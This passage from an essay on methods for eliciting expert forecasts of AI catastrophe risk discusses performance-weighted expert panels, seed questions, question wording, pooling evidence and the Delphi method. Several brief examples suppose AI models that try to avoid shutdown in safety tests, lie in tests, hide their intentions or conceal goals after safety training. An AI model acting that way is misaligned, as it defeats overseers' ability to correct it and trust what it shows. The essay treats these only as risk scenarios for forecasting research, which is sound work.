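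It's harder to tell exactly which experts those are. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions, eight experts received weight at least once. Seven of those eight got anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out.

Bolger and Rowe raised a more basic objection in 2015, that unequal weights are unlikely to bring much benefit because it is so hard to construct a reliable and valid measure of experts' substantive expertise. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had not used the extensive public data on expert performance. Those data are a good answer to the claim that weighting brings no benefit on held-out seed questions. But they don't settle whether the test is valid, because the held-out questions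 resemble the ones used to set the weights, and the real questions may resemble neither.

### When one surprise affects many questions

The chi-square comparison assumes that the seed questions are independent. Calleo points out that their answers often share a cause, as when a worldwide rise in political violence pushes up the numbers in every region. A calibrated expert who didn't foresee that rise will then miss on many questions at once. In simulations with 100 closely related seed questions, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05. In three real panels, on political violence, terrorism and oil, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions contained about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

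The Delft figures may therefore exaggerate how badly experts do. If the seed questions in all 45 studies counted as only half as many, the share of experts with scores below 0.05 would fall from 75% to 53%. That is still about ten times the share expected from calibrated people.

A shared cause might also explain part of the result from the shuffling test. If oil production turns out higher than expected everywhere, an expert who habitually guesses high will do well on all the oil questions. Shuffling the answers would break up that expert's set of good answers, so the expert's lead would look like lasting skill even though it came from a habit that happened to suit those questions.

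Correcting the scores for dependence didn't improve the combined estimates in Calleo's simulations, and sometimes made them slightly worse. The cut-off had a larger effect. Without one, performance weights clearly beat equal weights on new questions, but with the usual optimised cut-off they gained little or nothing. Simulated experts are simpler than real ones, so this doesn't overturn the results from the 49 panels, but it is a reason to be careful with a procedure that gave all the weight to one person in 15 of the 33 newer panels.

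### Tested experts as a rival to the separated design

If the problem is that most domain experts are poorly calibrated, an organiser can keep them as assessors, test them and give weight to those who pass. The organiser then avoids the difficult task of getting everything an expert knows into a dossier, and can tell from the test whose probabilities to trust.

Recruiting enough people shouldn't be a problem. If a quarter of the 339 experts on the LEAP forecasting panel passed, about 85 would remain. A small panel is riskier, since no expert passed in about a fifth of the 33 newer studies.

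The separated design therefore has to do better than a group of tested experts, which is much harder than doing better than a typical expert. It may also have to do better than an untested group, since the equal-weight averages were well calibrated in most panels. The Delft studies don't show whether it would do better than either group, because none of them gave the experts' evidence to outsiders and scored the outsiders' estimates.

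Testing leaves some problems unsolved. An expert can pass every seed question and still be attached to a theory about AI that the questions didn't cover. People who chose the field because they fear AI would still be overrepresented among those who pass, and testing doesn't ensure that anyone reads the arguments.

The classical model doesn't require participants to be specialists, so the organiser could also give generalists the same seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) note that the Good Judgment Project did something similar when it selected its superforecasters, effectively giving zero weight to the other 98% of participants. But if results on almanac questions don't carry over to an expert's field, we shouldn't assume superforecasters' results on elections carry over to AI.

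Generalists might also fail a test on AI unfairly. Calleo's simulations compared people who knew only the usual spread of values with people who had specific information about each question. A surprise shared across questions hurt the first group more, because the second had partly anticipated it. When the seed questions were strongly related, 25.5% of the first group fell below 0.05 on the ordinary score, although all of them were perfectly calibrated. An organiser who tested generalists during a year of unexpectedly fast AI progress could easily reject good ones.

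### What seed questions for AI risk could look like

Colson and Cooke advise keeping seed questions as close as possible to the real question. This was easy in the Great Lakes panel, where the seed questions were about fishing in 2006 and some of the real questions were about fishing in 2025. Forecasters can't be tested on past AI catastrophes, so seed questions about AI risk have to cover parts of the process that might lead to one. The table gives some possibilities.

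| Part of the risk | Possible seed question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | In a laboratory trial with unpublished results, what share of novices completed a certain step with AI help? | Whether anyone who wanted to cause harm would try |
| Cyberattacks | How many of this month's newly reported software flaws will attackers exploit within 90 days? | Attacks much larger than any so far |
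| Loss of control | In an unpublished safety test, in what share of runs did the model try to avoid being shut down? | Whether models behave the same way outside tests |
| Human response | How many days will developers take to fix the next 20 serious faults that outsiders report? | How people would react to an emergency without precedent |

LEAP already collects low, middle and high estimates, which are close to what the classical model needs. An organiser could score these estimates as the questions resolve, provided the low and high ones stand for fixed percentiles.

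Unpublished results make good seed questions only if none of the participants has seen them. Staff at an AI company may know how a model did in the company's own tests, and would then score highly for having access rather than for judging uncertainty well. Questions about the near future avoid most of this problem, but the organiser has to wait for the answers.

Cooke and colleagues say that finding good seed questions takes deep study of the subject and preferably a domain expert on the organiser's team. For the ice-sheet panel, agreeing on the best set of questions took longer than writing them. Agreement would probably be even harder for AI risk, because someone who thinks the main danger is a model that hides its intentions may see no value in a test about software flaws.

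Dependence between questions is likely to be a serious problem too, since rapid improvement in AI models would affect the answers to the first three in the table. Calleo shows that if the surprises on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least *ρ*, any number of questions in the usual format is worth at most about 3.7/*ρ* independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about seven, even if the organiser asks a thousand questions. Seven independent questions are enough to identify someone like Assessor D, but not to separate A from C with any confidence.

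More varied questions would help, as would questions from different years, but a small set can be enough for a rough check. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models. Seed questions were enough to identify models that gave unreliable answers on every subject, and more questions made the weights for individual subjects more stable.

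### From next year's numbers to a 1% event decades away

The classical model's three percentiles can't express very small risks. Suppose an organiser asks how many people AI-aided biological attacks will kill by 2050. A forecaster who sees a 1% chance of any deaths and one who sees a 0.01% chance will both answer 0, 0 and 0, because even their 95th percentiles are zero. The organiser can still use the seed questions to set the weights and then ask for the probability separately, but forecasters would then be tested on a different kind of answer from the one the real question requires.

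The test also provides very little information about how well people judge small probabilities. With ten seed questions, a calibrated person should have, on average, 0.5 true values below their 5th percentile and 0.1 below their 1st. An organiser could switch to yes-or-no questions about rare events, but would need a great many of them. Suppose an assessor gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and none happens. The chance of that is 37% if the true rate is 1% and 90% if it is 0.1%, so the result favours the lower rate by only about 2.5 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 such questions without a single event.

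Even a perfect record of forecasting rare events a year ahead might not carry over to events decades away. Someone can be well calibrated about next year's software flaws because next year will probably resemble this one, but a catastrophe would most likely come from a change that made the old pattern useless. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk. The classical model does not solve this problem, because researchers have rarely been able to check its weights against the real questions.

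Colson and Cooke, crediting Morgan (2014), mention a further limit: there may be no predictive expertise to find where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. An ideal subject for the classical model is the toxicity of a new substance, which scientists could measure in principle even if they can't in practice. Whether governments would stop a dangerous AI project in time depends much more on human behaviour, and perhaps nobody is good at predicting it.

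Uneven weights are also more dangerous when people disagree as much as they do about AI. In the Great Lakes panel, dropping seven of the nine experts hardly changed the median estimates. But suppose two people pass the test, and one puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.4%. With equal weights, their average is 10.2%. If the weights were as unstable as in the ice-sheet panel, replacing three seed questions about software flaws or laboratory trials could move the combined estimate from 20% to 0.4%, even though nobody had learned anything new about the risk. It would be safer to use the seed questions only to exclude people who do as badly as Assessor D, and to give everyone else the same weight.

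The test is more useful if the organiser splits the risk into steps. Suppose a 1% estimate is the product of a 50% chance that AI will give attackers real help with a weapon, a 20% chance that someone will then use the weapon, and a 10% chance that the attack will get past every defence. Seed questions about laboratory trials could show whose estimate of the first probability to trust, but they would show little about who is right on the other two. If the last probability should be 2% instead of 10%, the final estimate is five times too high even if the first two are correct.

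## Writing the question and collecting evidence from domain experts

After choosing the assessors, the organiser must decide what to ask them and what to give them to read. The question must specify the event, how severe it must be to count, the date by which it must happen, and any assumptions the assessor should make. Studies of AI risk differ widely on these points.

| Who answered | Event | Date | Condition | Median answer |
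|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | 5% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive because of AI | By 2100 | None | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive because of AI | By 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Companies develop AI largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

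Part of the gap between the Harvard audience and the AI researchers may come from the condition that nobody holds AI companies back, which rules out one of the main ways to avoid a disaster. Estimates also depend on the threshold for harm. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, over five times their figure for extinction caused by AI.

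A question about extinction "because of" AI also needs a rule for what counts as causation. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) explains that the tournament counted only extinctions that would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the year before. An extinction would not count if AI started the collapse but played no part in its final years.

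### How the answer format changes the answer

People can give very different probabilities for the same event depending on the answer format. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates the tournament's extinction questions. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The institute then asked people from the same sample again, but this time it showed them ten example probabilities and had them fill in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for AI-caused extinction.

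The first of these drops is a factor of 750,000. By comparison, the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed on AI-caused extinction by a factor of eight. The result suggests that most of these people had no settled number in mind, though it doesn't show which format gives the better answer. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may choose a number that looks small, such as 1% when answering in percentages or 1 in a million in the other format.

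The institute changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. A cleaner test would show some people the same rare events as percentages, and ask others for "1 in X" answers after showing them only common events, such as rolling a five with a die. The effect is probably smaller among AI experts, who often had a view beforehand, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still be a factor of 750.

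*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies such as "3 in 10,000" may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%. It advises against comparing "1 in X" figures, because readers may mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500. It also recommends presenting a number in several formats. An organiser could follow this advice by showing assessors their answer as a frequency per million as soon as they type a percentage. Someone who entered 1% would see "10,000 in a million" and could correct their answer if that looked absurd.

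Numbers in the reading material can also anchor assessors. The tournament's background notes on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. This may have pulled the experts' answers towards 5%, although the superforecasters had access to the same notes and gave much lower estimates. It would be safer to keep other people's probabilities out of the dossier, at least until assessors have recorded a first estimate.

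AI researchers' timing forecasts also depend on whether they state a year or a probability. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found no clear guidance in earlier research on which format is more accurate. Assessors could answer in both formats and resolve any contradictions themselves.

### A probability mistaken for a share of votes

Bad wording can make it unclear what the answers mean. The monthly forecasting panel LEAP gave its experts descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked them what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. LEAP's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the question had not asked for the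 probability of each scenario.

The two numbers can differ considerably. Suppose an expert sees a 16% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.16 × 90% + 0.84 × 10%, or about 23%. If the organisers rewarded small absolute errors instead of small squared ones, the expert's best answer would be 10%, the share in the more likely case. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question by mistake, and others may have too, since the question was three and a half pages long.

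The institute corrected its report after readers raised the problem. It had a good reason for asking indirectly, because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the forecasts. An organiser who wants to know what experts believe and also score their forecasts could ask both the direct and the indirect question.

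According to the same critique, even the slow scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence. That scenario looks less extreme now than it did in 2025 because AI has improved so quickly. But people who expected less progress still had no suitable option, and a list of scenarios should cover everything the respondents might believe.

### What experts can supply instead of a number

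Once the question is clear, domain experts can contribute a great deal without answering it. They can describe the steps by which a disaster would happen. Assessors can then look for the least likely step, as superforecasters did when they judged the premises of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about AI risk. Experts can also supply data for each step, such as how often novices complete a laboratory procedure with and without AI help.

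Counterarguments are just as useful. Some tournament participants argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical problem, and that AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach millions of people in remote places. Specialists in pandemics or food supply could tell assessors how much these obstacles matter for a particular kind of attack.

Experts can also name events in the next few years that would change their minds, or estimate likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, if half of the AI models that will later escape human control would lie in a certain safety test, and a tenth of the others would, a lie in the test has a likelihood ratio of 5.

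### Pooling evidence and averaging opinions

Assessors can combine likelihood ratios with a simple rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose two experts both start with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and each has a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. Each expert's odds become 5 to 99, a probability of 4.8%. If the organiser averages their estimates, the result is also 4.8%.

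But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who sees both should multiply the odds by 5 twice, which gives 25 to 99, or about 20%. The average is less than a quarter of that because neither expert accounted for what the other knows.

If both experts relied on the same evidence, the correct probability is 4.8%, and 20% comes from counting that evidence twice. If their evidence partly overlaps, the probability is between the two. For example, it is 9.2% if the second piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of only 2 for someone who already knows the first.

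Averaging can also give an answer that is too high. If one expert has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 and the other has independent evidence with a ratio of 1/5, the two cancel and the probability should remain 1%. The experts' separate estimates are 4.8% and 0.2%, which average to 2.5%.

Overlap between experts' evidence matters more as the panel grows. If ten experts start from a probability of 1% and each have evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, each will say about 2%. The combined probability should be about 91% if their evidence is independent, but only about 2% if they all read the same blog post. The experts' probabilities are the same in both cases, so a dossier should trace each claim to its original source and group claims that share one. Two safety tests of the same model by the same method, for example, are rarely independent.

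Pooling also magnifies mistakes. If both experts in the first example say 20 when the true likelihood ratio is 5, the pooled estimate rises from 20% to 80%, while the average of their separate estimates rises only from 4.8% to 17%. People who are overconfident about probabilities may well be overconfident about likelihood ratios, since each is one probability divided by another. Assessors should therefore see the evidence behind each ratio and be free to change the ratio.

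This is a strong argument for combining the evidence, but not for having generalists judge it, because either expert could read the other's evidence and reach 20%. The separated design is justified only if someone else would weigh the combined evidence better than the experts would.

### Precedents in medicine, engineering, law and intelligence

One early study found that experts can notice the right things and still combine them badly. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes work by Einhorn (1972) on 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. Expert doctors scored features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a statistical formula that combined the doctors' own scores did.

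Dawes concludes that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". Similarly, *Making decisions from an interview* later found that mechanically combining ratings of separate qualities worked better than interviewers' overall judgments.

In both cases, though, a formula, rather than a generalist, combined the factors. Choosing the best weights for a formula requires a record of outcomes, and Dawes thinks it may take 15 or 20 cases for each factor. There have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate weights.

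Equal weights avoid this problem and can work surprisingly well. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology students correlated 0.19 with the ratings teachers later gave them. Giving equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of a student's previous college raised the correlation to 0.48, although the committee's figure came from only 23 students. A similar formula might help rank AI systems by how dangerous they are, but an assessor could not use it to determine whether the most dangerous one has a 0.1% or a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

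American studies of earthquake risk divide the work among experts with different roles. Many studies have followed guidelines by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Ake, Munson and colleagues (2018) updated the guidelines in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*. Resource experts present data without taking sides, and proponent experts argue for a particular model. Evaluators question both groups and decide how much weight each model deserves.

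The evaluators are also specialists, so this is a precedent for separating arguing from judging, but not for having generalists judge. Specialists may also notice more easily when a proponent is exaggerating. The most damaging earthquakes are so rare at any one site that the evaluators' probabilities are hard to check, so the guidelines' long use doesn't show that the results are accurate.

Forensic scientists in many countries report likelihood ratios and leave the verdict to a court. A scientist might report that glass fragments on a jacket are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect broke a window than if someone else did. The court also hears about motives and alibis, which the scientist may not know about. If 100,000 people could have broken the window and nothing else points to the suspect, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives only about a 1% probability of guilt.

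In the same way, AI experts and superforecasters could agree about the strength of the evidence and still disagree about the risk because they start from different probabilities. But AI safety researchers' likelihood ratios would depend much more on judgment than a forensic scientist's. A forensic scientist can measure how common a type of glass is, while AI safety researchers can't count how often a warning sign appears in worlds that do and don't end in catastrophe.

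The nearest precedent in intelligence work is Stastny and Lehner (2018), which compared written reports with the analysts' prediction market. The study's five readers scored very differently on the same reports. They were guessing someone else's probability instead of forming their own, so the study doesn't directly test the separated design. But it shows how much can depend on the reader when experts write in words rather than numbers. An expert who calls an attack "feasible" should tell assessors how many people could carry it out, what it would cost and how long it would take.

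### Using experts' warning signs

McCaslin and colleagues divided the work similarly when studying AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee first gave a probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would significantly change their estimate, and said what the new estimate would be. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

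The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the answers, a job they did not consider the experts' strength. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then shortlisted some questions and asked the same superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each. The forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if it happened.

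These answers show how much a question can be expected to reduce a person's uncertainty about extinction. For example, suppose someone puts the risk at 1% and sees a 10% chance of an event that would raise their estimate to 5%. By the researchers' measure, finding out whether the event happens would remove about 9% of that person's uncertainty. For comparison, the researchers also tested ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

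| Question | Origin | Average uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| How much revenue will deep learning earn? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will a major project to align very advanced AI succeed? | Websites | 0.28% |
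| Will AI pass a demanding version of the Turing test? | Websites | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison did better than every website question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions. This is encouraging evidence that experts know what to watch for. However, even the best question would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, so a single warning sign is unlikely to resolve most of it.

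The experts and superforecasters also disagreed about what the warning signs meant. If AI systems stopped many people from voting, moving freely or using their money, the superforecasters' average estimate would rise 13.4-fold, from 0.25% to about 3.4%. Among eleven worried experts who answered some of the same questions, the average estimate would rise only 1.9-fold, from 16.8% to about 32%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of about 14 and 2.3.

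Perhaps some experts expect a dangerous AI to hide its intentions, so that a disaster could come without this kind of warning. The averages come from at most eight superforecasters and six experts per question, so one strong opinion can change them a lot. Still, they show that a likelihood ratio depends on how a person thinks the disaster would unfold as well as on the evidence. Experts should therefore explain in the dossier how they think it would unfold.

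Organisers can't easily guess what experts will find important. The researchers asked five colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well to predict which questions those experts would find most informative, and the predictions were poor. A question about AI systems making purchases on their own had come from the bottom half of the list, but the experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030. An organiser who writes the dossier without interviewing specialists could leave out evidence that the specialists consider important.

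### What an hour of argument can do

A dossier gives advocates a chance to persuade people who may know little about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard study, is a small test of how strongly such people react. The audience heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A moderator then raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Eighty-nine people answered the survey both before and after the event, choosing from seven ranges of probability.

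| How much people had heard about the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. People who knew little about the topic changed their answers the most and gained the most confidence. Generalists who read a dossier on an unfamiliar subject would be in a similar position.

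These people may have learned something important, or they may have responded to a good speaker. We can't tell which from the study, because nobody knows the correct probability and no comparable audience heard a sceptic give the main talk. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree, even though the survey was anonymous. The fall among experts came from two people. Soares was also one of the study's two authors.

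Superforecasters may be much harder to persuade. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament's four months of discussion changed either side's views little. Collecting the evidence is a waste of time if assessors ignore the dossier.

An organiser can limit the influence of advocacy by giving both sides equal space and having each reply to the other. Assessors should record an estimate before reading either case. Half of them, chosen at random, can then read the worried side's case first, while the others start with the sceptical side's. If the two halves still give different estimates after reading everything, the order has affected their judgment, and the difference is a rough measure of that effect.

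### Evidence that never reaches the dossier

A dossier can mislead assessors by leaving out evidence, even if every statement in it is true. Suppose there are ten independent findings, five worrying ones with a likelihood ratio of 2 and five reassuring ones with a ratio of 1/2. They cancel, so an initial estimate of 1% should stay at 1%. A dossier with only the worrying findings would raise the odds to 32 to 99 and the estimate to 24%, while one with only the reassuring findings would lower the estimate to 0.03%.

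Recruitment can skew a panel of experts unintentionally. McCaslin and colleagues wanted experts with both high and low estimates, but recruited through recommendations from their funders and existing contacts. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%. They added the three superforecasters to compensate, but sceptical generalists may not know the best technical arguments for their own position.

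An organiser can set a minimum number of experts for each side and keep looking until both sides reach it. Deciding what counts as relevant evidence before searching for it also helps. The dossier can then list everything the search found, including studies with no clear result, and give a reason for each omission. Each side should check the list for missing evidence. This makes the dossier longer, so a short summary would be useful if both sides accept it as fair.

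Some knowledge is missing from the evidence because, as Bolger and Wright warned, experts often can't put it into words. Dawes gives the example of chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than other strong players but know which ones to look at. A list of the moves a grandmaster considered would not show how they knew to ignore the rest.

Einhorn's study suggests a partial solution, since the doctors could score what they saw in a biopsy even though their overall ratings failed. An organiser could show biosecurity specialists 20 laboratory procedures and ask which steps most beginners would fail at, instead of asking for a general account of why biological weapons are difficult to make. An interviewer can ask about past cases and surprising exceptions, which experts may not think to write down. Assessors should also be able to ask the experts follow-up questions.

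The organiser can also keep each expert's own probability private and compare it with the assessors' result afterwards. If an expert says 10% and the assessors say 0.5%, the organiser can ask the expert what evidence the assessors overlooked. If the expert remembers something important, the organiser can add it to the dossier. If nothing comes to mind, the expert may have knowledge they can't express or may be wrong, and the organiser shouldn't assume either.

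### How a novice can judge between experts

In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Because a novice generally can't check the experts' technical claims directly, Goldman considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what independent people say about their qualifications, their interests and biases, and their track records. An organiser can put all five in a dossier, but each has weaknesses when the subject is AI risk.

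The arguments may be less informative to an assessor than they seem, because an expert who answers every objection smoothly may know more or may just be a better debater. Written exchanges reduce the advantage of quick speakers, but fluent writers still have an edge. An organiser can ask specialists with no strong view on the overall risk to check individual technical claims. They might check whether a safety test produced the result an author reports, and whether the test's method could have caused that result. Neutral specialists are much easier to find for one test than for the whole question of AI catastrophe.

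Agreement among experts has the same problem as shared evidence. Goldman pointed out that a follower who would repeat a leader's view whether or not it was true adds nothing to the case for it. A hundred signatures on an open letter may therefore provide little more evidence than one. The dossier should show which experts examined the evidence themselves and which relied on someone else's conclusion.

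Qualifications show whether someone knows machine learning, but not necessarily whether they have studied the risk. Experts' interests can also bias them in either direction. Staff at an AI company may benefit from playing down a danger, while a researcher's funding may depend on people taking it seriously. Authors should disclose these interests, but a biased person can be right, so assessors still have to examine the evidence.

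Track records avoid some of these difficulties because a novice can check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. In Goldman's example, predicting an eclipse takes astronomy, but anyone can see whether it happens. The dossier can include each author's past forecasts about AI and their answers to any seed questions. In the 2022 tournament, however, short-run accuracy had almost no relation to views on long-run risk, so a good record is a reason to trust an author about next year's AI models, but not necessarily about extinction.

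The organiser can also make the assessors' job manageable by asking both sides to agree on which technical claims divide them most. Suppose their disagreement depends largely on whether safety training would remove a model's hidden goals or only teach the model to conceal them. Assessors could spend most of their time on the evidence on that question and then give two estimates of the overall risk, one for each possibility. If the two estimates are 8% and 0.5%, the organiser knows how much the risk estimate depends on a technical dispute that the assessors may be unable to judge.

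## Structured discussion: the Delphi method and its successors

Assessors who can't settle a technical dispute from a dossier will want to ask the experts and hear what the other assessors think. A conversation can clear up a misreading in minutes, but it can also let the most confident speaker change everyone's estimate. Starting with the Delphi method in the 1950s, researchers have tried to keep the benefits of discussion while limiting that influence.

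### How the Delphi method works

Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. They asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers, which they gave anonymously, ranged from 50 to 5,000. After more questionnaires, the range narrowed to 167 to 360.

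*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) reports that the experts' answers converged during the experiment. The highest answer was 100 times the lowest at the start and about twice the lowest at the end. Nobody has been able to check whether the experts converged on the right number.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) lists three features of the method. Participants answer anonymously. The organiser runs several rounds and shows participants a summary of the group's answers between them. The final result is a statistic, such as the median of the last round's answers, so nobody has to agree to it. Dalkey designed these features to avoid three problems with meetings: the person who talks most has too much influence, much of the talk serves people's own interests rather than the problem, and people feel pressure to conform.

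Early versions of Delphi asked for reasons mainly from people with unusual answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes how the organiser invited anyone outside the middle half of the answers to defend their estimate or reconsider it. This is an efficient way to collect objections, but people near the median never have to explain themselves, while everyone else must do extra work or move closer to the middle. On AI risk, someone with an unusual estimate may have misread the question, or may be the only panellist who knows about an important safety test. It would be fairer to ask everyone for reasons.

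### RAND's experiments with students

In 1968 Dalkey's team tested the method on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students answered about 350 questions with answers that could be found in an almanac, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Between rounds they usually saw only the group's median and quartiles (the limits of the middle half of the answers).

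The answers moved much closer together after this feedback. The median's accuracy improved more often than not, but the gain was small.

In the first round, the median's average error rose in proportion to the spread of answers, so a narrow spread suggested a more accurate median, although the correlation on individual questions was only 0.26. After feedback, a narrow spread is weaker evidence of accuracy, because people have seen one another's numbers and moved toward them. An organiser should therefore report the spread of both the first private estimates and the final ones.

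Dalkey also compared questionnaires with meetings. Two groups of five graduate students each answered 20 questions, half by discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on seven. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about a quarter of the time.

In a second experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions in three rounds, first alone, then after seeing the medians and quartiles, and finally after talking in groups of two or three.

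| Stage | Median more accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seeing the group's numbers | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After the discussion that followed | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Both stages together | 11 | 0 | 9 |

Dalkey concluded that discussion makes group estimates worse more often than not. These results support the weaker conclusion that discussion didn't help, because nine improvements and eight deteriorations are what we would expect from chance.

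A study by Campbell, which Dalkey describes, favoured questionnaires more clearly. Graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators, some by the Delphi method and others by whatever method they liked, including talking freely. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indicators and the other forecasts on two. Campbell then had all the groups meet and agree on answers to a few of the questions. The meetings made the Delphi groups' answers worse in seven cases out of nine, but improved the other groups' answers in six out of nine. Perhaps the Delphi groups had already made the easy corrections, and talking mainly led them to undo some.

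These experiments are a poor guide to what happens when experts talk to generalists. Dalkey's students had little to teach one another because they had similar backgrounds and received no new information during the sessions, whereas a virologist and a superforecaster know very different things.

### The later record

Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the studies that had accumulated by then in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*.

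| Delphi groups compared with | Delphi better | Tied | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statistical combination of separate individual answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Excluding ties, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The evidence that the Delphi method beats ordinary meetings is much weaker, since five wins to one could easily be luck. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that it beats other structured ways of running a group. Many of the experiments used students and a simplified procedure, and a count of wins doesn't measure their size. Still, the review gives organisers a decent reason to let assessors revise their estimates after feedback instead of averaging their first answers.

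### Why revising helps, and when it doesn't

If everyone moves toward the median, the median stays where it is. Suppose five assessors put a risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 8% and 20%, and then each moves halfway to the median. Their new estimates are 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 5.5% and 11.5%. The range has halved and the median is still 3%. But the average has fallen from 6.8% to 4.9%, even though nobody has learned anything about the risk. Estimates of AI catastrophe tend to be lopsided in this way, with a few very high numbers, so an organiser who reports averages could mistake conformity for new information.

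The median can improve only if some people change their minds about the question itself. This apparently happened in Dalkey's second experiment, because the median's accuracy changed on 12 of the 20 questions after people saw the group's numbers. Across the RAND experiments, how much people revised their answers depended on how far their first answers were from the median and from the truth.

In *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) looked more closely at who revises their forecasts. Probability forecasts improved when people saw either a statistical summary or other people's written reasons, but not when they answered again without feedback. People whose initial forecasts were more accurate changed them least. This would explain how a group can improve, because its less accurate members change their forecasts more. But people also moved toward the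 majority view when it was wrong, and written reasons did not prevent this.

So people move toward both the truth and the majority. On almanac questions, the two usually lie in the same direction from an outlying answer, which is partly why the method works there. On AI extinction risk, nobody can tell whether they do. A panellist who won't change their forecast may know more than the others or may just be stubborn. Confidence doesn't show which, because in the same study it had no relation to how much people changed their forecasts.

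Exchanging reasons seems to make revisions better but less frequent. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (1996), Rowe and Wright found that people who read others' reasons were less likely to change their forecasts than people who saw only the median, but when they did change them, the new forecasts tended to be closer to the truth.

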